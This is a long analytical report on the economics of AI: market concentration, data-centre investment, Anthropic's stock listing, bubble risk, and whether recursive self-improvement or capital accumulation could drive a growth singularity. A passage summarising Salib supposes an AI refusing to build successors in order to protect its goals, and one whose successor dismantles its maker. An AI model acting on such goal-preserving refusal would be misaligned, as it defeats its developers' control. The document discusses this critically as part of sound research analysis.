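Moggi expected the market for applications to stay open to small firms, while Butterick expected AI companies to try to take their own customers' business. Coding tools so far support Butterick. Menlo Ventures estimates that between 2025 and 2026, yearly revenue from the AI labs' coding products grew from $1 billion to $24 billion, while other companies' grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. The labs' share of that market rose from about a quarter to about 70%, but the independent companies' growth shows that the labs haven't driven them out. The leading labs' share of all business spending on AI rose from 50% to 69%.

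### What competition authorities have found

Regulators often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. On Menlo's figures, the index for business spending on model APIs rose from about 2,800 to about 4,100 in one year. A regulator might define the market more broadly to include consumer chatbots or models that companies run on their own machines, which would change the score.

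Competition authorities have focused on the cloud so far. In July 2025 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority concluded that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers changed provider each year. In January 2025 staff at the US Federal Trade Commission warned that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic could limit other developers' access to computing power and engineers, and make it more expensive for OpenAI and Anthropic to change cloud providers. The staff didn't conclude that any company had broken the law.

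The Commission demanded information from Anthropic in October 2026, but the demand concerned consumer protection, privacy and product safety rather than market power (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*).

### What the investment has to earn

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up the capital spending of the five hyperscalers, in billions of dollars.

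| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
| Alphabet (Google) | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The totals include some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. None of the companies had issued formal figures for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's spending from contracts, leases and statements about future capacity. The 2026 total is about 2.4% of US national income, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s.

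Spending has become more evenly split among the five companies as it has grown. Amazon's share was 41% in 2022 and is forecast to be about 26% in 2026. None of these rich companies seems to be pulling away from the others.

The spending pays off only if the equipment earns a lot. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value each year and that investors want a real return of 15% because AI is risky. Each dollar of equipment then has to earn 40 cents a year, more than the 33 cents that Albrecht considered demanding. In the Wachters' model, investment up to 2027 leaves the five companies with about $1.67 trillion of AI capital, which must earn about $670 billion a year after wages and other running costs. About $420 billion of that would replace worn-out equipment, and the remaining $250 billion would be the investors' return.

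Today's sales are well short of that. Menlo estimates that businesses worldwide were spending on AI at a yearly rate of $177 billion in September 2026. The Atlanta Fed (2026) estimated from a survey that private American firms would spend about $280 billion on AI in 2026. Both figures are revenue before costs, while the $670 billion is after costs. The figures somewhat understate what hyperscalers earn from AI, because they leave out consumer spending and the advertising that AI helps Google and Meta sell. Business spending also grew more than fivefold in a year, so even much slower growth could close the gap in a few years.

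Wachter and Wachter work backward from investment and infer that, if the companies are investing sensibly, they must believe AI has become about 2.7 times as productive. Their model then allows for two more jumps of the same size, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. AI adds about 5% to US output by 2030 with neither jump, 20% with one, and 58% with both. They call the last case "singularity", but it implies growth of about 8% a year, far below Nordhaus's 20% threshold.

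The 2.7 measures what companies seem to believe, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point to the late 1990s, when companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers wanted. A race can also lead sensible companies to build too much in total. If five companies each expect to win 40% of the market, together they will build twice what the market needs, and some will win less than they expected.

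Even if the companies are right, the building boom may not last. If no further jump arrives, yearly investment falls to about $441 billion, less than half of the 2027 estimate, because the companies only need to replace old equipment. Data centre owners could cope with that drop, but Nvidia would have a very bad year.

### The stock market

Stock prices already reflect much of the expected success. *It's a Concentrated World* (Carlson, 2026) reports that the ten largest companies make up almost 40% of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, up from 17% in 2015. They also earn almost 40% of the index's profits, in line with their share of its value. Most other countries' stock markets are more concentrated. In South Korea, the top ten companies make up about 80% of the market, and two of them make up nearly half.

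Some of the largest American companies have little to do with AI. In *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets*, Bianco (2026) found that 41 AI-related companies made up 48.68% of the S&P 500 in October 2026: 29 that work directly on AI, eight utilities and four makers of capital equipment. The list is generous, because power companies sell most of their electricity to homes and ordinary businesses. Of the earlier booms Bianco compared, only nineteenth-century railways took a larger share of the market.

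These figures measure how much of the market depends on AI, not how few people profit from it. The 41 companies compete with one another, and millions of people own small stakes in them through pension funds.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each and raised $93.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). The price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, less than the $2 trillion some had expected. The shares rose above $110 on 1 December.

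Anthropic's revenue grew more than tenfold in a year, to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The company still reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter, after a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year.

Most of this loss involved no cash payment. Anthropic raised money partly through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. When the company's value rises, the shares it may have to hand over are worth more, and it records the increase as a loss. If an investor lent $1 billion and can now exchange the loan for shares worth $5 billion, the company reports a $4 billion loss, though its bank balance hasn't changed. Franzen finds that $72.4 billion of the first-half loss came from notes and similar instruments, and another $8.7 billion from other non-cash charges. The loss from running the business was $693 million in the first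 half and $567 million in the third quarter.

Anthropic's spending commitments are a bigger risk than its losses. *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, with $70 billion due before September 2027. The total is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. One equipment lease costs $125.2 billion over five years. About 80% of revenue in the first half came from customers who pay for what they use. Many of them have made no long-term commitment and could leave, but Anthropic would still owe the money.

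Some of Anthropic's suppliers are now also shareholders. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, about 1.7% of the company. Anthropic will spend much of its money on chips and computing power, some of it from these same companies. This gives them a reason to keep Anthropic in business, but part of the demand for their products now depends on money they provided.

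Control of Anthropic is much more concentrated than ownership. The seven founders will hold 50.1% of shareholder votes through a single special share. ABC News' *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (2026) estimated that each founder would keep a stake worth a little over $17 billion. Together, the seven stakes come to about 9% of the company. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy a share of Anthropic's profits, but outsiders could not gain control by buying shares.

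### Do the listings spread the gains?

Two of the most valuable private companies in AI have gone public within six months, including SpaceX, which owns xAI and raised $86 billion when it listed in June 2026. Trammell and Patel expected the gap between rich and poor investors' returns to narrow if AI firms listed while still growing quickly, as these two did.

Ordinary savers can own the shares without choosing them. In May 2026 Nasdaq changed its rules so that very large newly listed companies can join its main index quickly, and funds that copy the index then have to buy their shares. Many American retirement accounts hold such funds. Anthropic probably can't join the S&P 500 before late 2027.

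But the listings came after most of the growth so far, and OpenAI is still private. Anthropic's value rose from nothing to $1.5 trillion in about five years, and nearly all of that gain went to founders, employees and private investors. The shares sold to the public in November are about 6% of the company. Someone who bought at $83 had gained about a third by 1 December, but the company would have to reach $15 trillion for them to make ten times their money.

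The two listings therefore weaken the claim that AI returns stay in private companies, but most of the claim about unequal returns still holds. Anyone with savings can share in future gains, although a few people own most shares. The early gains have already gone to a small group, and the next company to grow this fast may also wait to list until it is worth a trillion dollars.

### Could the boom end in losses?

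Nvidia has already earned its $65.3 billion, while Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation is a guess about future earnings. The two are connected because Nvidia's profits come from companies that are spending in the hope of future profits.

Current profits may overstate future ones because chip sellers record revenue faster than buyers record costs. When a cloud company buys $100 of chips, Nvidia records $100 of revenue immediately. If the chips last four years, the buyer records a cost of only $25 a year. The two companies' combined profits therefore look high in the year of the purchase and lower afterwards. This makes the ten largest companies' 40% share of S&P 500 profits less reassuring than it sounds, since some of those profits would shrink if investment slowed.

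Investors had begun to worry before Anthropic listed. The Straits Times reports that they sold big technology shares heavily in late October 2026, after company results showed enormous spending and little sign yet of a return. The companies still kept raising money. Meta and Alphabet had launched plans to do so on public markets, and Oracle said on 2 November that it would go ahead with a $20 billion plan despite doubts about its financial exposure.

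In a Levy Economics Institute paper, Wray calls AI the biggest bubble so far and compares its financing with the deals that led to the 2008 crisis. The dot-com crash left cables and other equipment that proved useful later, but Wray expects the AI bubble to leave mostly waste. The contrast is partly justified, because fibre-optic cable lasts for decades while AI chips may be worth little after four years. However, AI buildings and power connections last longer than the chips.

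Demand was still strong in the spring of 2026, when renting an AI chip cost about 30% more than at the start of the year. But in October, spending on AI among Ramp's customers rose by only 1.65%, and by Kharazian's count Anthropic's token sales to them grew by 0.5%. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. Companies that have promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars need fast growth, though a few slow months don't amount to a crash.

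A crash would make runaway accumulation less likely, as El Louadi's description of the boom as a bubble implied. But it might leave fewer companies in control of the industry, because cash-rich companies could buy bankrupt rivals' data centres cheaply.

Some of the gains would also survive a crash. Shareholders would keep the $28.1 billion that Nvidia paid them in the October quarter through dividends and share buybacks, and early investors who sold before the crash would keep their gains. The losses would fall on whoever still held the shares and bonds, including retirement savers whose index funds had just bought in.

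## Recursive self-improvement compared with capital accumulation

The companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres are betting on both capital accumulation and recursive self-improvement. The same equation can describe both feedback loops, which allows a direct comparison.

### One equation for both loops

Call the thing that feeds itself x. It could be a stock of machines or the ability of an AI system. Suppose the amount added to x each year depends on how much of it there already is:

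dx/dt = a·x^p

The left-hand side is the yearly addition to x, a sets the pace, and p measures how strongly further gains depend on the current level. Dividing the addition by x gives the growth rate, a·x^(p − 1).

Ordinary reinvestment has p = 1. If each unit of capital produces A units of output a year and owners reinvest a fixed share s of it, the capital stock grows by s·A times its size each year. Doubling the stock doubles the yearly addition, so the growth rate stays at s·A. With A at 0.5 and s at 0.2, capital grows at 10% a year and is about seven times as large after twenty years.

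If p is 1.5, growth still starts at 10% a year, but the rate rises with the square root of x. It reaches 20% a year once x has quadrupled, and 100% a year once x is 100 times its starting level.

| Year | p = 0.5 (growth slows) | p = 1 (steady growth) | p = 1.5 (growth speeds up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

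In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for when the level becomes infinite if p is above 1. Starting from a level of 1, this takes 1/(a·(p − 1)) years, or 20 years when a = 0.1 and p = 1.5. If p is 1 or less and a stays bounded, the level never becomes infinite. Even with p above 1, the date can be far off. At p = 1.1, with the same initial growth rate of 10% a year, it is 100 years away, and by then some limit outside the equation would almost certainly have taken over.

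Growth can also speed up forever without output becoming infinite on any date. Trammell and Korinek show this for an economy where machines make machines and the number that each one can build in a year rises at a steady rate. If growth starts at 10% and the growth rate itself rises by 5% a year, the economy is about 31 times as large after twenty years, compared with about 7 times at a constant 10%. Output remains finite in every later year.

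Capital alone can have a p above 1 if large amounts of it are more productive per unit than small amounts. Jafari and colleagues find that this does not guarantee runaway growth, because machines wear out. Suppose capital adds 0.1·K^1.5 a year and loses 20% to wear. The stock then shrinks if it starts below 4 and runs away only if it starts above 4. Large university endowments have earned higher returns than small ones, which looks a little like this, but those returns came from other people's businesses, and no fortune can outgrow the whole economy for long.

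### When research speeds itself up

For AI research, the quantity in the equation is the level of the software. Epoch AI, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, defines software progress by how much less computing power a developer needs to reach the same ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the gain at about sixfold a year. At that pace, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $170 million next year.

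If AI systems do the research, doubling the efficiency of their software lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. But research also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. This feedback loop accelerates only if each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles software efficiency.

Suppose a lab's AI researchers took a year to double the level of the software, so there are now twice as many of them.

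- If each doubling of total effort doubles the software, the next doubling needs twice as much work as the last one. Twice as many researchers do it in a year again, and growth is steady.
- If each doubling of effort quadruples the software, the total only has to rise by 41%, and the next doubling takes about eight and a half months. This is the p = 1.5 column in the table.
- If each doubling of effort raises the software by only 41%, the total has to quadruple. The next doubling takes two years and the one after that takes four.

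In the third case, AI systems improve their successors in every round, which is recursive self-improvement by any reasonable definition, but the improvement still slows down.

### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

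(research labour)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

Ten times as many researchers with the same chips therefore make progress only about 3.5 times as fast. If the number of AI researchers grows with the software but the computing power for experiments stays fixed, each doubling of effort has to improve the software about 3.5-fold, instead of twofold, for progress to accelerate. The required improvement would be smaller if better software also reduced the computing power each experiment needs.

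The exponents are one person's judgement, and the bottleneck could be tighter. Its tightness depends on how well researchers can substitute for chips, just as the effect of accumulating capital depends on how well capital can substitute for workers. If the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips were 0.5 and both mattered equally, an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the pace of research until somebody built more chips.

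The forum post *My picture of the present in AI* applies this reasoning to a lab's daily work, guessing that AI makes engineers about 1.6 times as fast but speeds up overall AI progress by only 15% to 20%. The overall speedup is smaller because engineering is one part of research work, research work is one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress. The rest comes from more training data and larger training runs.

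### What AI did for AI research in 2026

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests a larger effect. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

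Kwa, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI models, considered what the eightfold increase in code implies. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code and half on other work, such as deciding what to build, and each piece of code still needed the same amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double their output. Eight times as much code would mean that other work had taken up at most an eighth of their time, or that much of the new code is code nobody would have bothered to write before. Anthropic's account suggests that some of it is. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

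Anthropic's controlled tests are more informative. The company regularly asks its newest model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic also asked a group of AI agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, and the agents closed 97%. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

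AI is weaker at choosing what to work on. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments when one of them had taken a wrong turn, and asked its models what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% in November 2025. Because the test only included moments when researchers had made mistakes, the 64% doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than they do.

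Anthropic also cites the length of task that AI can complete by itself, which it says has recently doubled every four months instead of every seven. Its examples are tasks of about four minutes for its best model of March 2024, an hour and a half for a model a year later, and twelve hours for one a year after that. The length rose about 22-fold in the first year and eightfold in the second, so growth slowed across these three models. Any case for acceleration has to depend on the wider set of models.

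#### Is the pace really doubling?

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that a small METR team spent eleven weeks on company data, staff surveys and about fifteen interviews. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

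The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors, so the result is hard for anyone else to check.

AI progress has also sped up before, for other reasons. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of many benchmarks began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that developers began training models to reason step by step. AI systems did little AI research then, so the new training method was probably responsible. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline, so the recent doubling comes on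 top of the earlier speedup.

A one-off jump can also look like the start of a trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that Anthropic may have been catching up with competitors or may have trained an unusually large model. Its Mythos model cost about five times as much to use as earlier ones, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can't make its models five times larger every few months.

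Tadepalli's objection is the most relevant to the comparison with capital. METR found that faster growth in *training* compute didn't explain the acceleration, but researchers also use chips for experiments. If AI makes researchers faster, a company has good reason to buy them more chips, which also speed up progress. In Greenblatt's model, doubling both research labour and experimental compute doubles the pace of progress, and the chips account for 45% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that counting these chips reduces AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration to less than half. If that is right, some of the acceleration that looks like AI improving itself comes from the company spending more on chips.

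Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much of its AI research is done by AI and how it divides its computing power, as it proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic defines the threshold as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In the filing for its stock-market listing, the company said it might meet the threshold imminently. Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds is the doubling condition again, and a single estimate of the current pace can't show whether the next doubling will be faster or slower.

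#### What the companies' own curves show

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, which measures their error in predicting text they have not seen before. The logarithm of this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. That is seven times as fast, but the faster rate covers only a few months, and the test text is OpenAI's own code, which may favour models trained heavily on programming.

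Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded by publishing Anthropic's curve and explaining that such curves cover only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and developers reward good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Progress in pretraining could therefore stall while models kept getting much better, or the reverse.

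Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in what models can do, and that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If algorithms drive most progress, a rich company can't simply buy a lead, but it can test more algorithms if experiments need a lot of compute. Kaplan argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, so Anthropic evidently takes the possibility seriously.

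### Why the research loop might stall

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI may soon automate AI research but doubts that this would quickly produce superintelligence in every field. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise. They are good at programming because the internet is full of programs, but for most work, such as negotiation, it contains only people's descriptions of the work, which are a poor substitute for practice.

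Reed thinks simulations don't solve this, because an AI in a data centre can't tell whether its simulated customers behave like real ones. Even in programming, software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs. An isolated AI could therefore improve its scores without getting much better at the job.

Reed's argument fits the 2026 evidence fairly well. METR's doubling mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, as do Anthropic's most impressive results. But AI research also has plenty of clear scores, so the argument gives little reason to expect the loop to stall there, and more reason to expect the gains to spread slowly to fields such as medicine or management. Reed thinks superintelligence is possible but will take a lot of real-world deployment to reach.

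Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI would have the same reason to fear a smarter successor that people have to fear AI, since the successor might have different goals and push its maker aside. For example, a system whose goal is to make paper clips might build a more capable one to collect steel, and the steel collector might take apart the computers that its maker runs on. An AI clever enough to see this danger, but unable to guarantee its successor's goals, would refuse to build one. Salib therefore predicted that AI would plateau at around human-level ability.

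Salib's argument is neat, but it applies only to an AI that can choose. In 2026, companies decide what to build, and their models help build their replacements when asked. The argument would apply if AI systems gained enough independence to refuse, and developers would have reason to worry about any system that did. It also assumes that the AI wants to preserve its own goals, which may be true of some systems and not others.

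In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think advanced AI will be transformative but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how quickly this happens. A hospital, for example, can't reorganise itself around a new model every three months. They want more evidence on recursive self-improvement but don't rule it out. The limits they describe would slow the effects of self-improvement more than self-improvement itself, because AI companies have already reorganised their research around AI. These limits would also slow capital accumulation, since owners can't earn much from automating offices that are still working out how to use the software.

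### Capital accumulation can cause a singularity

In some economic models, capital accumulation produces the singularity. Trammell and Korinek conclude that automating production alone, so that machines can build more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research would raise growth further, but might not have such a large effect by itself. In their survey, automating production is therefore the more dependable route to explosive growth, although automating research gets most of the attention.

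Nordhaus's growth model, published in final form in 2021, has no machines that do research. Computing gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, and the effect on growth depends on how easily information can replace other inputs. If information and other inputs are gross complements, the other inputs limit growth, and cheap computing becomes a small part of the economy. If they are gross substitutes, firms can keep replacing scarce inputs with computing, and growth keeps rising.

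A rough calculation with the production function used earlier shows why the falling price of computing matters. With a capital weight of 1/3 and an elasticity of 1.25, which Nordhaus used in a simulation, the return on each unit of capital can fall to about 1% of its current level as capital accumulates. If machines never improved, owners would stop investing long before the return fell that far. But if a dollar bought 20% more computing every year, the improvement would offset the whole fall in about 24 years, after which growth would keep rising. This acceleration requires both accumulation and technical progress, even though no machine designs another.

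In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) reach a similar result by an argument close to Reed's. AI needs data about a particular task to perform it well, and businesses produce that data by doing the task. Suppose a logistics company uses AI to plan some of its deliveries. Each delivery generates data that improves the AI's planning, so the AI becomes worth using for more deliveries, which generate more data.

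With a fixed amount of capital, this loop is powerful but slow. The share of tasks that people perform shrinks as a power of time. For example, it might halve each time the elapsed time doubles, from 50% after ten years to 25% after twenty and 12.5% after forty. Automation continues, but people always still do some jobs because using machines for them costs more than it is worth.

When Farboodi and colleagues then let people in their model save and invest, growth explodes in finite time, but long-run wages stagnate. Growth explodes even if capital wears out quickly, returns to extra data diminish quickly and the tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Data never wears out, and it makes machines better at the tasks they already perform and extends them to new ones. Investment keeps adding machines that can use this data.

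Farboodi and colleagues' model also has versions in which growth doesn't explode. If data from one task doesn't help with others, and customers can easily switch to the goods that machines make well, capital can accumulate in a few data-rich tasks while people keep doing the rest, and wages then grow without limit. They also note that Jones and Liu (2024) found that automation and more productive capital could together produce steady growth if goods are gross complements. Growth explodes in some of these models and not in others, but capital accumulation is not an alternative to the explosion in any of them.

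Natural resources give another reason to think the loops depend on each other. In Trammell and Korinek's version with a fixed supply of land, an economy that accumulates machines without improving its technology eventually stops growing, while one with steady technical progress grows exponentially. The capital loop alone would therefore stall, and the research loop is one way to sustain it.

### How each loop can feed the other

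Spending money on more chips can turn a slowing research loop into an accelerating one. Suppose each doubling of research effort improves software 2.5-fold, and the pace of research follows Greenblatt's model. If a lab's supply of chips for experiments never grows, each software doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. If the lab doubles its chips every time its software doubles, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the last. The pace stays constant if the lab increases its chips by about 37% per software doubling.

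The money for those chips comes from customers and investors. A lab that improves its software and wins more sales can afford more experiments, so its revenue determines whether it is above or below the break-even point. Anthropic's revenue has grown fast, but it has still relied on investors to help pay for computing power. This loop could reverse in a crash. If investors stopped lending, software gains that had looked self-sustaining might turn out to have depended on rising budgets.

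Self-improvement can also concentrate profits. If two companies follow the same p = 1.5 curve, with one always a year behind, the leader's software is 21% better than its rival's after ten years, 2.25 times as good after eighteen, and four times as good after nineteen. On a steady 10% growth path, the leader's advantage would stay at about 11%.

A company four times ahead can charge much more, or use its AI to enter other industries. Reed expects something similar for a different reason. If useful data comes only from doing real work, AI companies may take over industries one at a time to get it. By the same argument, those who already have the data, such as hospitals and factories, would have bargaining power and could use it to claim a share of the profits.

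Copying works against this, as it did in the race between two firms. Software progress of sixfold a year makes last year's best model cheap to reproduce.

### Four possible combinations

Fast growth and rising concentration are separate questions, so there are four possible outcomes. In the table, "fast" means growth above Nordhaus's threshold of 20% a year, and "concentration" means the share of wealth that the richest few people own.

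| | Concentration rises | Concentration stays about the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | One company automates its AI research, keeps its best models for its own use and spends the profits on more chips. | Machines build more machines, but consumers still spend most of their money on things that need human work, and savers of all kinds own the machines. |
| **Ordinary growth** | AI improves slowly but is good enough to replace many office workers. A small group of owners keeps the savings and reinvests them. | Companies take decades to reorganise around AI, competition keeps its price low, and taxes offset any extra return to owners. |

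Trammell and Korinek describe an economy that could end up in the top-right cell, which may seem the least likely. Machines produce other machines with no human help, while consumer goods always need both people and machines, with an elasticity of substitution between them of exactly 1. If capital earns a third of the income from consumer goods and the stock of machines grows by 60% a year, consumption grows by 20% a year, and workers still receive the other two thirds of that income. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it needs that exact elasticity. If the elasticity were slightly higher, labour's share would fall, and keeping wealth spread out would depend entirely on wide ownership of capital.

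For advanced AI to lead to runaway capital accumulation rather than a singularity, three conditions must all hold. AI has to be good enough to raise owners' returns. The loop in which AI research improves AI has to slow down, even though the same owners have a good reason to spend those returns on speeding it up. And machines have to stop short of doing nearly all the work, because otherwise accumulation by itself could bring fast growth.

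If AI stopped improving at around human-level ability, as in Salib's plateau, there would be no intelligence explosion and no technological singularity in Good's sense. But machines with that ability could still do most jobs, given suitable robots, and their owners could keep building more of them. Growth might then pass Nordhaus's threshold, in which case capital accumulation would have caused an economic singularity without a technological one.

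The bottom-left cell is still plausible. El Louadi's evidence of rising research costs, Reed's doubts about data and a shortage of chips could all slow research for years while firms automate work that today's models can already do. The clearest sign would be software progress slowing while AI companies gave their researchers more and more computing power. METR's October 2026 findings point the other way, though the part of the speed-up that came from extra chips would disappear if the companies stopped buying them.

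## What income and growth statistics show so far

Lab studies can show whether AI research is speeding up, but Nordhaus defined an economic singularity by economic growth, so it would have to appear in national statistics. Output and output per worker would grow faster each year. Under runaway capital accumulation, growth might stay ordinary while capital's share of income rose year after year and the richest people held more and more of the wealth. Capital's share rises in both cases, so on its own it is a poor guide to which one is under way.

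### Nordhaus's six indicators

Nordhaus proposed six signs that an economy was approaching a singularity:

1. Capital and labour are gross substitutes.
2. Productivity growth speeds up.
3. The capital share of income rises.
4. The stock of capital grows faster than output, perhaps at an accelerating pace.
5. Computers, software and other information capital earn a rising share of income.
6. More and more productivity growth is missing from the standard economic accounts.

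William Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near before the current AI boom. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's Transformation Tracker now repeats part of his analysis every month with newer data. According to the lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026), the tracker keeps his indicators for productivity growth, the capital share and information capital, and drops the other three. Up-to-date estimates of substitutability are hard to get, and nobody regularly measures productivity growth that the national accounts leave out.

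The lab dropped the ratio of capital to output because it could both rise and fall during a single transformation. Suppose an economy has $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output. The ratio might rise to 4 if companies build data centres before they know how to use them, then fall to 1 if machines become so productive that they run the economy almost alone.

The tracker has 12 indicators. The additions include growth in output, energy use and electricity generation, as well as the interest rate after inflation. Interest rates should rise before a growth explosion because people who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and will lend only for a high return.

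### How the tracker grades each indicator

For each indicator, the lab fits a straight-line trend plus fluctuations to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates many histories in which the trend stopped in 2010 and the indicator only fluctuated around its 2010 level. Finally, it compares the indicator's actual average over the latest year with the simulated averages. A value in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. A value in the bottom 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

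These were the results on 1 July 2026:

| Grade | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital share of income; software and R&D as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Interest rate after inflation; information equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and R&D; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along the supply chain |
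| Contradictory | None |

Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra workers and machines don't explain. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists seven neutral, three mild and two strong results for May, and the July results were slightly stronger.

If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put about 0.6 of the 12 indicators in the strong group, 1.8 in the mild group and 2.4 in the contradictory group. The actual counts are 2, 4 and 0, which is some evidence of transformation. But several of the indicators overlap, so together they provide much less evidence than 12 independent ones would.

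A bigger problem is that an old trend can earn a strong grade by continuing. Suppose a share rises by 0.3 percentage points every year, reaching 34% in 2010 and 38.8% in 2026. The rate did not change when AI arrived, but the tracker compares 38.8% with simulations centred on 34% and would probably grade the rise as strong evidence. The lab chose this baseline deliberately, because it counts a persistent trend as evidence. By its own notes, both indicators with strong grades continue a historical upward trend, so they show very little about whether AI has changed the economy's course.

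### How close production is to running without workers

The network-adjusted capital share, as the lab calls it, is the most direct test of whether machines can make machines. It is the part of each dollar spent on a product that goes to owners of capital throughout its supply chain.

Suppose a robot sells for $100 and is assembled in a factory with no workers. The factory's owners pay $60 for parts and keep $40. The parts makers pay $45 of that $60 in wages and keep $15. Even though assembly is fully automated, only $55 of the $100 goes to capital, and building more robots still takes more people. If capital's share were 100%, machines could go on making machines with no paid human work at any stage.

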